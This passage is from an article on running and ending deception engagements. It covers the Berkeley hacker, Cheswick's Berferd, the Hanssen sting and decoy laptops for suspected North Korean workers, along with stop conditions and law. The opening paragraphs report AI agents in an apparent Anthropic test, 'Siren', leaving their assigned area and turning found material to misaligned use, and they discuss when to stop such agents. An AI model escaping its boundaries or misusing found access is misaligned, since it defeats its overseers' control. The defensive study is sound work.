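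Figures from Siren allow a rough estimate of how weak this signal is. If a model reaches outside in 25% of 10,000 sessions and goes on to misaligned use in 1% of all sessions, and honeytokens catch 93% of both groups, the filter stops 2,325 sessions. Only 93 of those, or 4%, would have ended in misaligned use. Stopping at the first touch is therefore worthwhile if the average harm from misaligned use is more than 25 times the harm from a needless interruption. That condition is easily met on a hospital's production system, but perhaps not on a programmer's spare laptop.

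The case for stopping Mythos 5 is much stronger. Misaligned use occurred in 25.8% of its scenarios, so more than a quarter of its excursions would have involved misaligned use even if it had reached outside in every scenario. Stopping it would be worthwhile if misaligned use were only about four times as bad as an interruption.

If Siren had stopped every agent at the first touch, it would have shown how often models cross the boundary but not what they do next, and the fall in misaligned use from 25.8% to around 1% would have gone unnoticed. Stopping an agent limits the damage and is enough to establish whether it has left its assigned area. Finding out what it would do there requires letting it continue, which is worthwhile only if the outer barrier holds. It therefore makes sense for Anthropic to let agents wander in Siren and to end other tests at the first sign of an escape.

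A defender can sometimes eject an AI agent and still study how it might have continued. The defender stops the agent on the production system, rebuilds the scene in a sealed environment and lets copies of the agent continue from the moment it first touched the decoy. A single copy would reveal little. If the agent would misuse what it found in 4% of continuations, the defender would need about 74 copies for a 95% chance of seeing misuse at least once. The defender also needs access to the same version of the model and a record of everything the agent had seen, and the copies may notice that the scene is a reconstruction.

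## Running and ending an engagement: documented cases, stop conditions and law

Defenders can't copy a human intruder and rerun the encounter. If they eject the intruder too early, they never learn what the intruder would have done next, but they can't undo the harm if they wait too long. In the following cases the defenders chose to wait, and the risk to other people varied widely.

### Ten months at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory

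In August 1986 a computer at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California reported an accounting error. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how the staff traced the error to an intruder who had used a bug in a text editor to gain full control of the system. They suspected a student prank and let the intruder continue so that they could find out who it was.

The laboratory's staff expected a short exercise, but the trace took nearly a year, and by then they had other reasons to wait. The intruder was using the laboratory mainly as a route to military computers. Stoll argues that shutting him out would hardly have reduced his access to those computers and would have stopped the laboratory from watching him. The staff also couldn't have been sure of getting rid of him, because he might have left hidden ways back into any of several hundred machines.

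That worry was reasonable. He created an account on one obscure machine and first used it six months later. On another occasion he hid programs among the system's own software and used them almost a year later to regain full control, although someone had repaired the original weakness by then.

Other organisations bore most of the risk. Over ten months the laboratory watched the intruder attack about 450 computers and enter more than 30. Ejecting him would have prevented only the break-ins he couldn't have made by another route, and he had several routes. Before the laboratory noticed him, he had also entered a computer that was controlling a medical experiment, and Stoll thinks he could have severely injured a patient.

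The staff recorded the intruder with printers and separate computers attached to the incoming lines, which he couldn't detect even with full control of the system. An alarm paged an operator whenever someone used a stolen account. The operator could disconnect him if he began deleting files, or add noise to the line to imitate a bad connection if he reached for something sensitive. The staff usually warned the managers of the computers he attacked, and most of them shut him out at once. Only five sites contacted the laboratory after detecting an attempt themselves, but to the intruder it must have looked as if everyone except Berkeley had noticed him.

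The intruder rarely stayed connected for more than a few minutes, so telephone technicians in Germany could trace him to a particular city but no further. The laboratory therefore created fake files about computers for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, and set alarms on them. He found the files and spent more than an hour reading them, which gave the technicians time to complete the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to the fictitious secretary named in the files and asked for classified information.

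The engagement ended because it had achieved its aim. After the traces, the FBI assured the laboratory that the intruder would not try again, and the staff began to clean up. They could probably have finished sooner by planting the bait earlier, since the intruder's hour with the false files achieved what months of watching had not. But they needed some of those months to learn what would interest him.

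### An imaginary computer at Bell Laboratories

Cheswick's *An Evening with Berferd* describes a safer engagement. In January 1991 someone tried to use an old weakness in a mail program to get the password file from AT&T's internet gateway. Cheswick sent a fake one. Five days later the same intruder tried to create an account on the gateway.

Cheswick wanted to see what else the intruder had in mind, and to keep him busy while Stanford University, whose machines the intruder was using, traced him. Giving him a real account would have been too dangerous, and would have left Cheswick with no record of his keystrokes and a mess to clean up. Instead, Cheswick read the commands as they arrived, decided what an imaginary computer would have done, and faked the results. He made this computer badly run and very slow, which explained the delays while he worked.

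Around midnight the operator got tired. He shut the gateway down with a message about disk errors, but half an hour later he decided the intruder wasn't worth delaying a night's mail, so he switched it back on and went to bed. At 1:55 the intruder sent a command to erase every file on the machine, and tried again several times in the morning. Nothing happened, because no program was carrying out his commands. If the decoy had been a real machine with nobody watching, he could have destroyed it and any records stored on it.

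The intruder succeeded with that command on other systems. He was also using stolen accounts at Stanford, and the false password file turned up on a machine he had broken into in France. Cheswick told Stanford about the machines involved and called CERT, which coordinates responses to internet attacks. Cheswick hadn't realised that a trace would take weeks.

Over several months, Cheswick learned that the intruder was persistent, had a good list of security holes, and wanted military targets and new machines to disguise his connections. Cheswick had hoped that the intruder would spend more hours on the attack than he himself spent on the deception, but he admits that in the long run the reverse was true. Cheswick later built a "jail", a walled-off part of a real machine, which local experts considered very difficult but not impossible to escape.

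### A new job for Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, had spied for Moscow on and off since 1979. By November 2000 the FBI had identified him, but it still had to prove its case, according to The Star's *Robert Hanssen* (2019). It therefore offered him a temporary senior post in computer security at headquarters (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, *A Review of the FBI's Performance*, 2003). The FBI had created the post to monitor his daily activities without alerting him, Pluta told the court in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants*.

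Robert Hanssen started in his decoy job on 13 January 2001, and the FBI arrested him 36 days later. It couldn't have kept him there much longer, because he was due to retire that spring.

The post was only partly a decoy, because Hanssen worked in a real headquarters and still had access to FBI records. On 30 January, agents searched his car and found seven classified documents from the FBI's case database, several of them about current investigations. They photographed the documents and left them there. The FBI was relying on stopping the delivery rather than the theft, so it watched Hanssen and the hiding places where he and the Russians exchanged packages. On 12 February, agents found a package containing $50,000 at one of these places, copied its contents and put it back. Six days later, Hanssen left a package of classified material at another, and agents arrested him.

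On 5 February, the FBI searched Hanssen's briefcase and found a memory card with letters from the spy to the Russians, which Pluta calls "clear and unequivocal evidence" that Hanssen was the spy. Agents waited 13 more days to catch him in the act, as Time's *The FBI Spy* describes. That gave them evidence of an actual delivery, but they risked missing one. Hanssen pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether the letters would have been enough.

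While it waited to arrest Hanssen, the FBI also put off its own repairs so that he would not notice anything, a drawback that the mathematical models leave out. The FBI's *Robert Philip Hanssen Espionage Case* (2001) says that the bureau could not accurately assess the damage before the arrest without jeopardising the investigation.

A defender should assume that a suspect with wide access can read the defender's records. Hanssen regularly checked the FBI's database for signs of suspicion, searching for his own name and address and the places where he exchanged packages. In 1999 he discovered the hunt for a Russian spy, who was in fact Hanssen, because staff had put restricted documents into the database by mistake. The Berkeley intruder searched electronic mail for mentions of himself, so the laboratory's staff discussed him by telephone and planted false messages to reassure him.

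Before it identified Hanssen, the FBI spent a long time watching an innocent CIA officer. The investigators found no conclusive evidence against him but became convinced he was guilty, partly because he sometimes behaved ambiguously. They sent the Justice Department a 70-page report and asked whether it could prosecute him. The FBI later cleared him. In Wald's terms, the investigators had an upper threshold for concluding that he was guilty but no lower threshold for clearing him. More watching doesn't protect an innocent suspect if the watchers count every odd act against the suspect and give no weight to finding nothing.

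### Laptops for suspected North Korean workers

In 2025 Eldritch and García let a suspected North Korean recruiter use a decoy that he believed was an ordinary laptop. In *Smile, You're on Camera*, they attribute his activity to Famous Chollima, a division of the Lazarus hacking group that places remote workers in Western companies under other people's identities. The Hacker News (2025) describes this as the first time researchers had watched such operators work live.

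García pretended to be an American developer whom the recruiter's accounts had already contacted, and agreed to lend out his identity and laptop for a share of the wages. The "laptop" was a virtual machine with a false history of use, and it belonged to ANY.RUN. The company sells such environments and published the report of the operation on its own site, so readers have reason to be somewhat skeptical of its praise for the technology.

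Refusing the offer would have revealed little beyond the recruiter's sales pitch. By playing along, the researchers could see his tools and take up time he might have spent on a real victim. They could cut the machine's internet connection while leaving his remote session open, or crash the machine whenever he seemed about to do something harmful. After each crash, they persuaded him that it needed restoring to an earlier state, which erased his progress. This kept him occupied for weeks.

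To pressure the suspect, García invented a rival recruiter who offered better terms. The provocation led the suspect to bring in a colleague, who connected from the same network address, so the researchers learned that the two shared equipment. In a later session, the suspect copied his browser profile to the machine, which revealed AI tools for filling in job applications and suggesting answers during interviews.

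The researchers ended the engagement by letting him discover the deception. In the last session, they switched off the connection that made the machine appear to be in the United States. He saw that it was in Germany, checked the IP address's reputation, examined the hardware again and complained by message. They ignored him and shut the machine down. He had previously put up with repeated crashes and an internet failure that should have cut off his remote session but didn't, which suggests that a suspect who badly wants the decoy to be real may explain away many signs that it isn't.

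*Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2* describes a second operation, in which Eldritch and García founded a fake cryptocurrency company and hired three suspected workers, who used recorded virtual desktops. The operation exposed three servers that the workers used as relays, two of them almost unknown to security researchers. Such servers tend to stay in use for a long time, so finding them was probably more valuable than another list of browser extensions.

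This time the researchers staged an ending in which a friend, playing the company's absent co-founder, returned and confronted the workers. They left believing that an employer had caught them. Eldritch and García say that the workers still don't know about the recording, though they are unlikely to stay unaware for long now that the researchers have published it. The recruiter from the first operation also applied for a job. He had kept working after being ejected, and the earlier deception had not made him cautious enough to avoid the same researchers.

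### Official advice on delay

In its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called delayed containment dangerous, because an attacker could gain wider access or compromise other systems in a fraction of a second. It accepted that some organisations redirect an attacker to a sandbox to gather evidence, but told them to consult their lawyers first. It advised against other ways of watching an attacker. That standard would allow Cheswick's imaginary computer but not the Berkeley laboratory's decision.

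NIST replaced the guide in 2025 with recommendations based on its Cybersecurity Framework. Containing and eradicating incidents are still recommended outcomes, but the framework's published examples also include balancing quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly, so watching remains a legitimate choice.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is stricter, and its 2021 playbook for federal agencies reserves sandboxing an attacker for advanced security teams with mature capabilities. Because attackers often have several hidden ways in and can return to cleaned areas after a careless eviction, the playbook calls for a coordinated plan before eviction starts. A 2020 advisory from CISA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom lists blocking an attacker's addresses or resetting passwords too early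 among the common mistakes. These steps alert the attacker, who switches to other addresses or accounts, and the defender loses track of the intrusion.

Something similar happened in the Berkeley case. A defence contractor tightened access to its modems, which the intruder had been using, and he soon returned to the laboratory over different links. The contractor had blocked one of his routes without removing him from anyone else's network.

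Suppose an intruder has five independent ways in and the defender has an 80% chance of finding each. The chance of finding all five, and so evicting the intruder completely, is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If more investigation raises the chance for each to 95%, the chance of a complete eviction rises to 77%. That can justify a short delay, even on a production system, but the delay should end once the defender stops finding new ways in. This reasoning doesn't justify keeping the intruder for months to study its habits.

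### Stop conditions written in advance

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, asks planners to set gating criteria in Engage, its framework for planning deception operations. These are events that end an operation without further negotiation. The defender writes them down before the suspect arrives, because people already watching an interesting suspect can always find a reason to watch a little longer.

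A small organisation running a honeynet might start with this list, in which the numbers are only illustrative:

| Stop condition | Sign that triggers it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a production system | Any connection from the decoy to a real server's address | Cut the decoy's network automatically and eject |
| Attempt on a third party | An outgoing scan, login attempt or known attack | Block it automatically and warn the target; eject after a second attempt or if anything got through |
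| Loss of logging | No test record reaches the collector for one minute, or two logs disagree | Stop all outgoing traffic; eject if staff can't restore logging within ten minutes |
| Recognition | The suspect re-checks the machine's hardware or location, tests known signs of a honeypot, or sabotages the decoy | A person reviews the case within the hour and ejects if the suspect could plant false information |
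| Nothing new learned | No new tool, target or address by the review date | Eject, unless someone outside the team approves an extension |

The first three need automatic responses, because the fastest intruders move between systems in under half a minute. The recognition signs need a person's judgement, because innocent explanations are common. The suspected North Korean recruiter checked the laptop's hardware and location in his first session, apparently as routine, so a rule that ejected him for it would have ended the engagement within minutes. The same checks in the last session were a much stronger sign, because he made them just after the location had changed.

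"Nothing new learned" is the hardest stop condition to apply. Suppose each session costs $300 in staff time and risk, and a new finding is worth $5,000. Another session is worthwhile if it has more than a 6% chance of producing a finding. But at exactly 6%, a run of ten sessions still has a 54% chance of producing nothing. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 49 empty sessions and cost $14,700, nearly three times what the finding is worth. The defender therefore can't wait for proof that there is nothing left to learn. A fixed review date is crude, but it caps the loss, and the calculated stopping rules can help the defender choose it.

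Under this list, the Berkeley laboratory would have had to stop within weeks, because its intruder was by then attacking third parties. Stopping would have protected some of them, but the laboratory would probably have lost the trace. The staff used a milder response, creating line noise when he approached something sensitive. Graded responses like this are worth planning, but they also make it easy to avoid ever stopping. The laboratory had no decoy that could keep him away from other people's computers, and a defender who has one has much less excuse for tolerating repeated attacks on outsiders.

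The plan should also name someone on each shift who can end the engagement without asking permission, and specify what happens when nobody is on shift. Cheswick's intruder tried to erase everything while Cheswick was asleep. If a decoy runs a real operating system, the safest rule is to suspend outgoing traffic whenever nobody is watching.

### Monitoring and privacy law

Owning a honeypot doesn't give a defender an unlimited right to record what people do in it. The US federal Wiretap Act generally bars private companies, as well as police, from intercepting electronic communications. It has exceptions for a party to the communication, for anyone with a party's consent, and for network providers protecting their own rights and property. Since 2001 it has also allowed investigators acting with government authority to intercept a computer trespasser's communications if the computer's owner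 agrees and the other statutory conditions are met.

A honeypot's operator can plausibly claim to be a party to the commands that an intruder sends it. The claim is much weaker when the intruder uses the honeypot to relay a conversation with someone else, as one group did on an early honeynet. Some states add their own rules. California, for example, requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, which could matter to a defender who interviews a suspect on camera.

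Searching a suspect's accounts is even riskier. The recruiter in the first laptop operation left his mailbox open when the machine crashed. He asked García to close it, but Eldritch and García kept the machine offline and read his mail and workplace chats. The Stored Communications Act, another US federal law, restricts unauthorised access to stored messages. Leaving an account open isn't obviously permission to read it, so a defender in the United States who did the same would be taking a serious legal risk.

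In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation can apply to a honeypot's logs because a network address may count as personal data. Network security counts as a legitimate interest under the regulation, but the defender may collect only the data it needs and keep it only as long as necessary. An endless engagement with no stated purpose would be hard to justify under these limits.

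In Europe, how long an employer secretly watches employees can affect whether the surveillance is lawful. In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a supermarket's use of hidden cameras after large unexplained losses. The court took into account that the filming lasted ten days and stopped once the employer had identified the thieves. An employer who kept filming for months after that would have had a much weaker case.

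Police usually need more authority than a private defender. The FBI searched Hanssen's office and car under court orders. In the Berkeley case, the laboratory could record the traffic on its own lines, but investigators needed a court order to trace the intruder's calls through the American telephone network.

### Liability to other victims

In 1988, Stoll raised the question of liability in the United States, asking whether the laboratory had become a party to the intruder's attacks on others by staying open. NIST similarly warned in its 2012 guide that an organisation which knowingly lets a compromise continue may be liable if the attacker uses its system against someone else.

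Under general principles of American negligence law, the defender's liability would depend largely on whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the defender took reasonable care. Watching the suspect makes foreseeability easier for a victim to prove, because the defender has a detailed record of what the suspect was trying to do. Limits on outgoing traffic, prompt warnings and written stop conditions help the defender show reasonable care, if the defender followed them. If a written plan required ejection after a second attempt and the defender ignored twenty attempts, the plan would be damaging evidence against the defender.

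There seems to be no reported American judgment against a honeypot operator for an intruder's attack on a third party, so the size of this risk is uncertain. The intruder may also be liable. Stoll estimated the Berkeley intruder's liability under California law at more than $100,000, including the cost of tracking him, but a defender has to find an intruder and sue him before collecting anything.

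### Entrapment

Entrapment is a smaller worry for most private defenders than many people assume. In US federal law, it is a defence to a criminal charge when government agents induced the crime and the accused was not already disposed to commit it. A company acting on its own is not a government agent, though it may become one if the police direct its actions.

Merely providing an opportunity does not count as inducement, but persistent persuasion can. The Berkeley laboratory left its false files on an obscure machine, readable only by their owner and a system manager, and the intruder had to break in to see them. Hanssen had been a spy for two decades before the FBI invented a job for him. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), by contrast, government investigators sent a man tempting letters for 26 months before he ordered illegal material. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because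 the prosecution couldn't prove that he had been disposed to order it before the letters began.

In England and Wales, by contrast, entrapment is not a defence, but since *R v Looseley* (2001) a court can halt a prosecution if the police caused the crime instead of offering an ordinary opportunity to commit it. In either jurisdiction, police who keep a suspect in a decoy for a long time and keep improving the bait make it harder to prove that the suspect would have committed the crime anyway. A private defender who wants only to dismiss an employee or block an intruder doesn't face that test, but if the case may end in a criminal court, the defender should talk to prosecutors before making the bait more tempting.
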